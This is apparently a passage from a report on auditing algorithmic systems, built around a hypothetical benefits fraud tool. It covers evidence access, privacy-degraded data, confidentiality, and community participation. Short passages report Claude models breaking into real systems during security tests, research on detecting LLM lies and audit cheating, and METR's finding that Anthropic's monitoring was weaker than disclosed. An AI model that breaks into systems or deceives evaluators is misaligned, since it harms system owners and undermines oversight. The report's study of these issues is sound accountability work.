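An auditor counting the claimants who gave up needs the agency's case files and a way to ask those claimants what happened, neither of which the vendor can supply. Kalkar and colleagues divide audit evidence into upstream information, which the developer holds about how it built the system, and downstream information, which comes from the system's use and which organisations often never collect. Affected people hold further evidence about their own circumstances and the decision's effects on them.

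### Who holds which evidence

| Holder | What it holds | What this can establish about the benefits tool | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The model, training data, test results and version history | Which facts raise a claimant's score, and whether the vendor tested for errors among honest people | What investigators do with a high score in this city |
| Agency | Scores, case files, complaints, and records of staff overriding a flag | How many flagged people the agency cleared, and how long their payments stopped | Why a claimant stopped replying, or whether a recorded fraud was really fraud |
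| Claimants | Letters, bank statements, tenancy papers and their own accounts | That a particular flag was wrong, and what the lost payment led to | How often this happens, or how the tool produced the score |

An auditor often has to combine these. Suppose the agency recorded 60 of its 150 fraud cases as fraud only because the claimant never answered the letter. The auditor picks 30 of the 60 at random, traces them all and finds that 20 were honest. If the other 30 are similar, about 40 of the 60 were honest, so the number of honest people flagged rises:

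450 + 40 = 490 of 600, or 82 per cent

The tool's overall accuracy would fall only slightly, from 95 to 94.6 per cent. In practice the auditor would not trace everyone, and people who had lost their homes would probably be the hardest to find.

Auditors with access to an agency's records can do much more detailed work than a newspaper could from outside. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an independent audit of a public employment agency, used five years of real decisions to compare how demographic groups fared at each stage of recruitment. Such audits are rare. Outsiders can file public-records requests, but *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of why organisations abandon algorithms, reports that these sometimes produce only part of the information. Data donated by affected people has filled some of the gaps.

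An outside request can also lead an organization to evidence it did not know it had. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed only while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

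### Michigan's unemployment system

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to detect fraud by comparing claimants' records with employers' filings and federal databases. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire through an online account. The state's auditor general later reviewed more than 22,000 fraud findings and concluded that 93 per cent involved no fraud, according to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026). Testing the software alone could not have produced this figure, because it required a review of the cases.

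The claimants' own lawsuits were slow to produce evidence and compensation. A class action against the agency went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice, over whether the claimants had sued in time and whether they could receive money damages. It settled in 2024, eleven years after MiDAS began, for $20 million among about 3,000 claimants, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal costs. A separate federal suit against the contractors who designed and installed the software produced the fullest record of internal evidence and settled for a total of $180,000 for four people.

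The agency's dependence on its outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data hindered later audits. Kalkar and colleagues base their account of this on *Algorithm Auditing Policies Rest on Flawed Assumptions About Public Sector Systems*, a 2026 conference paper by Nel Escher, Nikola Banovic and Ben Green. A law requiring an agency to open its records will achieve little if the agency cannot extract them.

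The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency responded to a critical audit in *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023). It said that a new "open system" gave it easier access to its data, and complained that auditors had raised more than a third of the findings before. Three of these repeated findings did concern federal programmes that had ended, but the others may have come up again because the agency had not fixed the problems.

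A city buying the benefits tool could avoid some of this by negotiating access into the contract while the vendor still wants the sale. Tech Policy Press' *AI audits need a power test not just a fairness score* recommends that public contracts guarantee access to documentation, change logs and incident reports. Kalkar and colleagues would go further and legally require developers to share upstream information with anyone officially auditing a deployed system.

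### How much data is enough

An organisation that has to share data may provide only a small sample, remove some columns or supply artificial records, and cite privacy as the reason. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated how these restrictions affect an audit. They trained models on two public datasets, one of about 26,000 people released on parole in Georgia and one of about 222,000 low-income New Yorkers. They measured racial disparities in the models' predictions using complete audit data, then degraded the data in various ways and checked whether an auditor would still reach the same conclusion. They repeated this on 100 random splits of each dataset.

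Small samples were often misleading. In one test, the parole model labelled Black people as likely reoffenders more often than white people, by seven percentage points. A quarter of the samples of 500 people showed a disparity in the opposite direction, as did more than a tenth of the samples of 1,000. The benefits tool would pose a similar problem, because a random sample of 1,000 of the agency's 10,000 claims would include only about 60 flagged ones. The share of honest people among those 60 could by chance be anywhere from about 64 to 86 per cent.

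When an auditor ran the model on records that lacked an important column, a large disparity could seem to disappear. Artificial records, which software generates to resemble real ones, understated the disparity in every case where one existed. An agency that supplied artificial records might believe it was cooperating.

Simple totals did better. For the benefits tool, the totals would be four counts for each group of claimants: honest and flagged, honest and not flagged, fraudulent and flagged, fraudulent and not flagged. An agency can protect individuals by adding random noise to each count, a technique called differential privacy. In the version that Zaccour and colleagues tested, a number called ε sets the strength of the protection, and the average size of the noise is 1/ε:

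ε = 0.5: average noise of 2

ε = 0.05: average noise of 20

Zaccour and colleagues found that noisy totals were generally reliable unless the sample was small or the protection extremely strong. Noise of 2 hardly affects a count of 450, but noise of 20 could make a count of 12 honest claimants from a small language group meaningless.

Aggregate totals have helped people with a real grievance. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated an algorithm the Dutch tax administration had used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The institute had only these totals and could not query the model, but its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

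The simulations assume that the auditor knows each person's race and true outcome. An auditor of the benefits tool would get the outcome from the agency's investigators, so even complete data would include the investigators' mistakes. Auditors also cannot tell from totals why the tool flags honest people, which is one reason Zaccour and colleagues want them to have individual records as well.

### When an auditor needs to see inside the model

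An auditor who tests a tool through its vendor must also trust that the answers come from the real tool. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured when access to a model's internals helps an auditor. They trained neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the networks' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the audited model they could see.

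The first task was to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups, using 1,650 small models built for the purpose. For the larger auditing networks, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Access to the model's internal workings reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

The second task was to detect cheating, in which a developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the detectors by how often they rated a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that saw only the model's final prediction scored about 0.5 no matter how many queries they made. Detectors with full access to the model's internal layers averaged roughly 0.7.

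The third task was to detect lies told by four large language models. Detectors with 3,000 transcripts but no access to the internal layers scored 0.90, while those with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer scored 0.92. Detectors with full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but averaged 0.67 on other kinds.

An auditor who wants to compare how often the benefits tool flags two groups should probably ask to run many test claims before asking for the code. If she suspects that the vendor treats her test claims differently from real ones, running more of them will not help. She would need to inspect the model itself or, as a possible substitute, get the agency's own logs and check whether the vendor's answers match the scores that real claims received.

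The exact figures should not go into a law, because the first two tasks used very small models and synthetic data, the third used one benchmark, and better detection methods might need less access. Goyal and colleagues also left out documents, staff interviews and logs, which would matter a great deal in an audit of a benefits office.

### What confidentiality costs

Organisations usually share sensitive material only if the auditor promises to keep it confidential. They have some good reasons, since rivals could copy a model and case files contain claimants' private details. But the promise can prevent an auditor from helping the people she is studying.

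Suppose the auditor finds that the benefits tool raises a claimant's fraud score when two families share an address. With this finding, a welfare-rights group could immediately advise people in shared housing to send proof of separate tenancies with their claims. But the vendor says that the rule is a trade secret, and the agency says that publicity would help fraudsters, so the auditor is not allowed to tell honest claimants why they are losing their payments.

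An auditor might be allowed to publish the effect of a fraud-detection rule without disclosing the rule itself, for example that half of the honest people flagged live in shared housing. This would give claimants enough information to act without revealing much to the vendor's rivals. A few fraudsters might learn something too, but that risk seems reasonable when three in four of the people flagged are honest. The auditor would have to agree on this with the vendor before seeing the records, because afterwards the vendor would know which finding it wanted to suppress.

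Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the discussions cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Another person with knowledge of past dealings said that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property.

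Confidential evidence can change a reviewer's conclusions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They agreed that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

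Anthropic could have vetoed that review or cut any part of it but did neither, so readers know that the public version gave too favourable an impression of the monitoring. They don't know what the withheld examples were, so they have to trust the reviewers' judgement. The reviewers themselves relied on a document that Anthropic had written.

Two weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR had much greater access for this assessment but could show readers less of its evidence. Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR's terms allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings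 depended on them. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The same terms applied to a companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An unwelcome finding can therefore remain in a redacted report, even if outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind it.

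A general description can sometimes replace a redaction. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic cut an entire incident from its public risk report. In a critique of the risk report, Claude judged the incident to be among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models and suggested that Anthropic could have published a general description of it instead.

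An auditor without legal powers has little to bargain with, because a company can refuse it access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. If the law requires companies to give access, auditors no longer have to offer silence in exchange, and legislators can decide what must stay secret.

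### What reaches a claimant

Kalkar and colleagues try to reconcile secrecy and publication by giving each reader a different amount of detail. The audited company and the body that oversees auditors receive the full report. A regulator or court also receives it if the company has to correct something. A panel settling a dispute sees the relevant parts. The vendor and the agency each receive the findings about their own role, without the other's secrets. Standards bodies and policymakers get anonymous patterns from many audits. The public gets a statement of what the audit covered, its overall result and its limitations.

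This would protect the vendor's code while letting the regulator act. But a claimant might read that the tool "does not meet requirements" without learning that most of the people it flagged were honest. Requiring the public statement to include the main error counts would give her something to cite in an appeal without revealing any trade secret.

Other arrangements also determine who sees the evidence:

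| Arrangement | Who sees the detailed evidence | What a harmed claimant could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered reporting | The company and the oversight body, and sometimes a regulator or court | Cite the public statement in an appeal, or ask a court to obtain the full report |
| Public summary, with the full report to a regulator | The regulator | Complain to the regulator, which can compare her case with the report |
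| Secure data room | Auditors, who cannot freely copy or keep the records | Nothing, unless the auditors may publish what they find |
| Vetted-researcher access under the EU's Digital Services Act | Approved researchers | Nothing in a benefits case, because the Act covers large online platforms and search engines |
| "Insufficient evidence" as a formal result | Nobody, because the evidence is missing or withheld | Argue that the agency cannot justify its decision |

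An individual claimant could not learn from any of these that she was wrongly flagged. If an audit found that the agency had wrongly investigated people, a law could require it to write to each of them, since it has their names and addresses. Such a letter would probably help her more than any published report.

The European system for researchers is still worth copying in one respect. Researchers, including those from civil society organisations, can ask a platform for data to answer a question they have chosen themselves. They must show that the request is necessary and proportionate. The platform may object and propose other data, but Zaccour and colleagues point out that it must justify any restriction and cannot refuse on commercial grounds alone. Under a similar law for public services, a university working with a claimants' group could apply to study the agency's files in a secure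 data room and look into abandoned claims, even if the official auditor had left them out.

### Missing evidence as a finding

A company that expects a bad result may prefer to withhold records. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want auditors to be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result, and to distinguish what passed, what failed and what they could not assess. METR (2026) did something similar in May when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that its model Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the claim, partly because of evidence from elsewhere, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish it.

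Sometimes the evidence has never existed. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people in Idaho challenged the state's decisions about their Medicaid support and sought its records of testing for accuracy and bias. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* recounts that the state had never done any such tests. An audit that reported only completed tests would not have shown that these were missing.

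Courts can count missing evidence against a government. The Dutch government refused to allow a technical audit of SyRI, a system that combined personal data to look for welfare fraud. A court in The Hague declared the system unlawful in 2020, mainly because the government had not been open enough about how it used the data. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) cautions that a court might approve a similar system if the government were more transparent, so the ruling did not decide whether such systems are fair.

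Claimants who get the evidence can win changes to these systems. In Arkansas, the state had to disclose evidence in court, which revealed that an algorithm gave people too few hours of care and ignored some medical conditions. The state replaced it in 2019, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies 30 disputes over government benefits by the challengers' access to evidence and by the outcome. It lists the Idaho and Arkansas cases as successes with full access, and a challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system as a failure with none. But Californians locked out of their unemployment accounts got the lockouts reversed without seeing any evidence. People with strong cases may also find it easier to win access, so the comparison cannot show how much the evidence contributed.

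Reporting "insufficient evidence" will discourage secrecy only if the consequences for the vendor are at least as serious as those of failing the audit. If a failed audit forces the agency to stop using the benefits tool while an inconclusive one has no consequence, the vendor is still better off losing the records. A law could remove this incentive by barring the agency from stopping payments based on the tool's score until an auditor has enough evidence to assess it.

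### Legal protection for outside researchers

Researchers who test a system without permission risk being sued as well as being refused access. Zaccour and colleagues report that companies' legal retaliation routinely puts outside auditors at risk, and that pressure from Meta forced AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, to stop investigating Instagram's algorithms.

At a workshop in October 2024, many speakers called for "safe harbors", which protect good-faith researchers from legal action. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council explained that existing law covered security testing of software, but that legislators needed to extend it explicitly to testing for bias, discrimination and other harmful outputs. A researcher who looks for a data leak in an agency's benefits tool might therefore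 have clearer protection than one who tests whether it discriminates. If the second researcher tested the tool by submitting invented claims, the agency might even accuse her of fraud.

The newer American provisions, such as AB 1405's ban on retaliation against auditors' employees and the proposed federal immunity for IVOs, would not help a newspaper or a claimants' group that tested a system uninvited.

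A safe harbour would be most useful for systems that anyone can try, such as chatbots. To audit the benefits tool, outsiders would also need a right to see the agency's records.

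## Who counts as an affected community and who can speak for it

An auditor with the agency's records can list everyone the benefits tool has scored. She still has to decide which of them the tool affects, whether it affects anyone else, and who can tell her what those people want.

NIST, the US standards agency, defines affected individuals and communities broadly in *Appendix A* of its framework for managing AI risks. The term includes everyone a system affects "directly or indirectly", even if they never interact with it. NIST lists end users, advocacy groups and the general public separately.

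In the benefits case, the city agency is the customer, its investigators are the users, and claimants are neither. "Stakeholder" usually means anyone with an interest in the outcome, including the vendor's shareholders, so a city could hold a stakeholder meeting that no claimants attend. The general public includes taxpayers, who benefit slightly when the tool catches fraud.

The word "indirectly" makes NIST's definition hard to apply. When a claimant's payment stops, her children go short, her landlord waits for the rent and the corner shop sells less. The definition covers all of them. An auditor who tried to consult them all would have little time left for the 450 honest people the tool flagged.

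### The all-affected principle

Political theorists face a similar difficulty with democracy. A vote cannot settle who may vote, because someone must first decide who can take part in it. One solution is the all-affected principle, under which everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* traces the idea to Roman law and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl himself had doubts about the principle, and recalled a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

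The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the principle sets no natural limit on who gets a say. Suppose a city can afford either the benefits tool or longer library hours. Buying the tool affects claimants, and extending the hours affects library users. Who is entitled to take part would then depend on the result, which nobody knows until the city has decided. The city could instead include everyone whom any of the options could affect, but it could also have spent the money on roads or foreign aid, so almost anyone in the world might have gained.

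Goodin accepted this conclusion, writing that we should in principle give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world" (quoted in Lagerspetz 2015, *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*). He knew this was impractical and suggested, as a fallback, that international law might compensate people for the effects of decisions in which they had no say.

Lagerspetz objects that the principle then cannot show where to draw the boundary of a democracy, which is what theorists wanted it for. If the ideal has no boundary, they need some other principle to draw one. It also does not follow that a larger group is always closer to the ideal than a smaller one.

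Including too many people can also do harm. Lagerspetz imagines a decision that affects 1,000 people but on which a million others may vote. Goodin had argued that people with nothing at stake would vote at random and so cancel each other out. But random votes cancel only roughly. The standard deviation of the gap between the two sides would be:

√1,000,000 = 1,000 votes

Even if all 1,000 affected people voted the same way, they would lose about one time in six. Lagerspetz himself replies that outsiders don't vote at random, because they bring prejudices and mistaken ideas of their interests. A citywide vote on the benefits tool might well depend on what people who have never claimed benefits think of those who do.

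Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, questions whether being affected by a decision entitles anyone to vote on it. Job candidates have a lot at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They can demand that the committee consider them fairly. Miller thinks the same holds for most decisions. People have a claim to due consideration, sometimes to a hearing, and less often to a share in making the decision.

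An auditing body does not need a single electorate. It can consider the effects on landlords and shopkeepers, interview claimants, and share control of the audit's questions with a smaller group. Fung and Gray describe a modest use of the all-affected principle as a "tripwire", meaning that someone should investigate if a decision harms people who had no influence over it.

### Legal interest, severity and lack of exit

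The auditor still needs a way to tell who should get a hearing and who should get more. A test of legal interest is the easiest to apply. For example, a claimant whose payment stops can appeal, but her landlord cannot. The test resembles the all-subjected principle, the main rival to the all-affected principle. Valentini defines it in *Who Should Decide?* as giving a say to all and only those subjected to a decision. Miller generally prefers this principle as a basis for voting rights, because people under an authority that can coerce them need protection from domination. For an auditor, though, the legal test is too narrow because it covers only people whose interests the law already recognises, and AI may harm people in ways that legislators have not considered.

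Severity depends on the harm itself. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), voluntary guidance on assessing AI's effects on human rights, breaks severity into scale (how serious the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches and for how long) and reversibility. An assessor estimates the probability of harm separately. She also considers exposure, which is the proportion of a group that the system harms. Suppose 500 of the 9,800 honest claimants live in shared housing, and the tool flags 225 of them along with 225 of the other 9,300:

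Shared housing: 225 / 500 = 45 per cent

Everyone else: 225 / 9,300 = 2.4 per cent

The two groups receive the same number of wrong flags, but an auditor with time for only one set of interviews should probably choose people in shared housing.

Lack of exit concerns whether people can avoid the system without losing too much. Thomas Christiano, a contributor to Fung and Gray's volume, observes that the party with more at stake in a bargain usually has less power over its terms, because its alternatives are worse. A benefits claimant cannot take her claim to another agency the way a shopper can close a chatbot she dislikes, so the agency has little commercial reason to care what she thinks.

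Severity of harm seems the best guide to whom an auditor should look for first. People who cannot opt out of the system seem to be the ones who need more than a hearing. Legal interest matters most after the audit, when someone has to seek a remedy.

### Hard cases

Claimants who do not know about the tool can meet all three tests, but they are hard to find. They will not answer a public call for people harmed by AI, because they think they have a problem with their paperwork. An auditor with the agency's records can pick claimants at random and write to them. If she waits for volunteers, she will mostly hear from people who already know about the tool, perhaps because they had a lawyer.

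Job applicants whom the same software rejects may never meet. Their interests also conflict, since a correction that gets one of them an interview may cost another hers. Whether they can escape the software depends on how many employers use it. Suppose an applicant applies to ten employers with different tools, each of which has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting her, independently of the others. The chance that all ten reject her is:

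0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006, or about six in a million

If all ten employers use the same tool and it makes the same mistake every time, the chance is 30 per cent. An auditor who examined only one employer would find the same error rate in both situations.

Workers abroad who label data for an AI system are affected by the work of building it rather than by its decisions. Many work for outsourcing firms and may have no legal claim on the developer. The work can harm them, for example by exposing them to disturbing material, and their freedom to leave depends on what other jobs exist. Valentini's argument about the Brexit referendum suggests another reason to include them. As Fung and Gray recount, she could not vote because she was not a citizen, but she thought she was entitled to some influence because she contributed to the cooperative arrangements that the vote would change. Data labellers similarly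 contribute to an AI system. An audit of wrong flags in one city would probably miss their concerns, so these belong in an audit of the vendor.

A tool that directs police patrols can divide a neighbourhood. Shopkeepers may want it after a run of burglaries, while young men whom officers keep stopping may want the city to scrap it. Both groups may suffer serious harm and neither can easily move away, so a test of who is affected cannot settle which group is right. An auditor who announces what "the community" wants has taken a side, so she should report the disagreement and who holds each view. Giving the smaller group a vote may not protect it. Miller warns that a majority may carry on as before, or even harden its position when new participants challenge it.

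With catastrophic risks, the affected community is everyone. Fung and Gray begin with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which helps some countries and harms others. An AI system that could help someone start an epidemic raises the same problem. Everyone could suffer serious harm and nobody can opt out, so neither criterion distinguishes one group from another. Melissa Lane, another contributor to the volume, argues that the people most affected by climate change should still have more influence than others. In an epidemic, those might be people who live far from a hospital. Otherwise, elected governments seem the least bad representatives, although most have little power over the few companies that build the most capable models.

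### Who may speak for claimants

Even when an auditor knows whom a system affects, she cannot talk to all of them. Lagerspetz holds that representation is a form of participation only if the people represented can authorise their representative. Someone who speaks for future generations may improve a decision, but future generations did not choose her. By this standard, several common ways of representing a community fall short:

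| Representative | Who authorises her | Who can remove her | Whom she may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected delegate | Claimants who vote | The same voters, at the next election | Claimants who did not hear of the election, and outvoted minorities |
| Officer of a membership organisation, such as a claimants' union | Its members | Its members | Non-members, especially people who claim for only a few weeks |
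| Advocacy group's spokesperson | The group's board, with its donors' money | The board, and indirectly the donors | Claimants whose problems do not fit the group's campaigns |
| Person chosen by lot | Whoever organises the draw | Usually nobody until her term ends | People missing from the list, people who decline, and small groups by chance |
| Individual with lived experience | Usually whoever invites her | Whoever invited her | Anyone whose experience differs from hers |

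Elections give delegates the clearest authority, but the people with the most at stake can be outvoted. Among honest claimants, the 450 whom the tool flagged would be outnumbered by the 9,350 it left alone, and each flagged claimant would need about 21 votes for the two groups to have equal weight. Angell and Huseby discuss whether people should get more voting weight the more a decision affects their interests. To assign extra votes in the case of the benefits tool, the organisers would need to know whom it had wrongly flagged, which the audit is supposed to find out.

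A random draw avoids the bias towards people who volunteer, but a small panel can easily miss a small group. If 5 per cent of claimants live in shared housing, the chance that a panel of 12 includes none of them is:

0.95^12 = 0.54, or 54 per cent

The organisers could reserve places for them, but only if they already suspected that housing mattered. They might learn that from a claimant with lived experience. Her account is good evidence of how the tool can go wrong, but it gives her no authority to accept a settlement on behalf of the other 449.

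The people running a project often choose who represents the community. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) examined 37 AI projects that involved outsiders in design or development, though these were not a representative sample. Researchers or practitioners usually recruited the participants, most often the system's users or people who created its data. One project building a tool for healthcare workers left out patients, partly because they were difficult to engage. A benefits agency could easily make the same choice by consulting its investigators and leaving out claimants. In an earlier interview study that Kim and colleagues cite, 70 per cent of practitioners said their samples lacked inclusivity.

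### Arnstein's ladder

A representative may take part in a decision without having any power over it. Sherry Arnstein, a former adviser on citizen participation to the US housing department, described this difference as a ladder with eight rungs in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). On the lowest two, manipulation and therapy, officials try to educate or "cure" the participants. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which Arnstein called tokenism because officials still make the decision. Participants gain real power only on the top three, which are partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

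If the agency posts a notice that it uses the benefits tool, it is informing claimants. If it holds a meeting, writes down their complaints and then decides alone, it is consulting them. It shares power with them only when it cannot act without their agreement, for example when a claimants' union must also approve the score that triggers an investigation.

Advocacy groups have asked for affected communities to share in decisions about AI. In comments on a draft of NIST's framework, the ACLU, a US civil-liberties organisation, argued that these communities should be key decision-makers, with more than a "consultative" role. Data & Society and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law urged the Council of Europe to give marginalised groups a part in deciding whether and when to deploy AI. The Council's final guidance recommends meaningful involvement, especially for people who are at particular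 risk or have little influence over a system. But it lets public authorities or the team responsible for the AI system decide how to engage people, and they may limit engagement to consultation or skip it altogether.

Full community control does not suit every part of an audit. Claimants might reasonably decide whether the auditor looks into abandoned claims, since they know what they lose when they abandon one. But they should not decide how many of those claims were honest, because they have a stake in the answer and the agency could dismiss a count they controlled.

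### Participation without influence

Mona Sloane and colleagues criticise "participation washing" in AI. As Kim and colleagues summarise the critique, designers benefit at the participants' expense and manufacture consent for decisions they have not made democratically. For example, a vendor might hold three workshops with claimants, change nothing, and then mention the workshops in its next bid. The workshops would take up the claimants' evenings and make the tool look more legitimate.

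Participants can also be excluded from the most important decisions even when they have a say in others. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that community members and frontline workers rarely have the power to help design the measures used to judge an AI system. Claimants could, for example, spend months discussing the wording of the agency's letters without influencing the auditor's choice to measure overall accuracy.

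One reply is that imperfect representation may be better than none. An auditor who waits for a properly elected claimants' delegate may wait for years, and in the meantime the vendor and the agency will choose the questions. Even an unelected adviser can point out that people stop answering letters because they have moved. Fairtrade's coffee producers also achieved something with a minority of seats.

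The reply is convincing when participation adds to what claimants can already do, but not when it replaces a stronger option. If the agency cites its workshops as a reason to reject an outside audit, or makes participants promise not to sue, claimants would be better off staying away. An auditing body could reduce this danger by publishing what claimants asked for and what it did in response, and by letting them publish a dissent or withdraw their names. This would make it harder for a vendor to present claimants' attendance as agreement.

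### Who is missing from AI evaluation

Audits sometimes leave out a whole group because its problems are hard to measure. Alex Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology told the same workshop that when advocates asked why New York City's hiring audits did not cover disability, they were told that disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. She suggested advisory councils drawn from affected groups.

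Other groups are missing because of where they live. Adan and colleagues, in their study of African evaluation projects, describe a project led from Barcelona that tested AI on fetal ultrasound scans. Hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied scans, and ten people from African institutions received credit as co-authors for collecting the images. None of them had a documented role in the design or analysis. The project ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so the cost of hardware doesn't explain their exclusion.

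Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by an international network of ten government AI institutes, of which Kenya's is the only African member. In the 2025 test of AI agents, the automatic scoring software was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute contributed tasks on fraud, but the test's leaders controlled the scoring, and the network had no Indian member. The people best placed to notice the errors therefore had little control over the scoring software, though the records cannot show that this caused the errors.

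National income does not fully explain who runs the tests. Canada's institute, like Kenya's, is not documented as having run a model in any of the three exercises. Adan and colleagues relied on published documents, so they cannot tell whether either institute chose its role. Some African teams have kept control of their evaluations at modest cost. A South African team, for example, tested how well AI recognises sentiment in local languages, using its university's hardware, some rented computing and volunteers, with no outside funding.

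Granting Kenya's institute more authority would not by itself give a voice to the people its tasks were about. The institute is a government body, and Kenyans who lose money to scams cannot instruct or replace its staff.

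## Audits carried out with or by affected communities

Some auditors share decisions with the people a system affects, or work under their direction, but in 2022 few professional auditors could show that they did. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini listed 438 people at 189 organisations connected with AI auditing, interviewed ten leading figures and sent a survey to contacts at every organisation. Of the 46 auditors who answered a question about involvement, 19 (41 per cent) said it was critical to involve the people most at risk of harm. Only two supplied a document showing that they had involved them.

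The other 17 may have been sincere, since many auditors had signed confidentiality agreements and few shared documents of any kind. The survey concentrated on professional auditors and did not systematically include community groups that do their own audits, so it probably missed the people with the most evidence to share. But the interviews suggest a real gap. The head of internal audit at a social media company had watched workshop participants put up "lots of sticky notes" but never seen the results reach the model, the code or the data.

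### Degrees of involvement

Involving a community can mean holding one meeting or handing over control of the data. Consultation, which Arnstein counted as tokenism, leaves the decisions to the auditor. In user-reported testing, people try out a system and report whatever seems harmful, usually to the company or researchers who set up the test. In a jointly designed audit, affected people and auditors agree on the question and the method. A community-led audit goes further, because affected people choose the question and share control of the evidence and its use. For the benefits tool, the forms might look like this:

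| Form | Who chooses the question | Who controls the evidence | What claimants do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The auditor | The auditor | Describe their problems at a meeting or in an interview |
| User-reported testing | Whoever runs the test | Whoever runs the test | Enter invented claims and report scores that look wrong |
| Jointly designed audit | The auditor and a claimants' group | Usually the auditor | Help decide what to measure and how to collect data safely |
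| Community-led audit | The claimants' group, with the auditor's advice | The group and the auditor | Choose the question, share control of the data and decide how to use the findings |

Auditors do not always use these labels consistently. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, describes the method of the Eticas Foundation, which has audited several systems in Spain. One was Azul, which the insurer Zurich uses to price life insurance by estimating a client's age, smoking status and body mass index from a face scan. Eticas wanted to know how Azul treated people with Down syndrome. Cedown Jerez, an organisation that had supported such people for years, helped recruit participants, who donated their data. Eticas could hardly have done the audit without this help, but recruiting participants is different from leading an audit, and this one seems closer to joint design. Galdon-Clavell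 and colleagues say that communities have taken part in their audits to different degrees.

### Choosing the question

An auditor working alone tests only the hypotheses she thinks of, so Eticas starts by listening to people to choose which system to audit. The auditor and the community then study how the system works in practice, map everyone involved, check what data they can lawfully get, find allies and design the method. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues advise them to discuss at this stage what the community will do with the results. This is sensible because a lawsuit and a publicity campaign may need different evidence.

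Auditors can rarely measure a complaint straight away. *FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a union of ride-hailing drivers in Colorado worked through this problem. The union had failed to get a state transparency bill passed in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had found the companies' lobbyists more authoritative because the lobbyists could cite internal data. The researchers had a grant to support community-led audits, and one of them approached the union that June.

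Drivers wanted to know whether the apps were treating them fairly, and many suspected that platforms deliberately stopped them from qualifying for bonuses. To test this, they would have had to photograph each offer on their screens in the 15 to 30 seconds before it vanished, often while driving. In July an organiser suggested measuring the take rate, the share of the passenger's fare that the platform keeps. Members had heard from passengers who had paid far more than the driver received. The take rate covers only part of what drivers meant by fairness, but an auditor can calculate it from two figures for each trip.

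A claimants' group might begin with the complaint that payments stop for no reason. The auditor could suggest counting the days between a flag and the next payment. Claimants should be able to reject that measure if it misses what matters to them. For example, an agency could restore payments quickly but never explain the flag.

### Gathering the data

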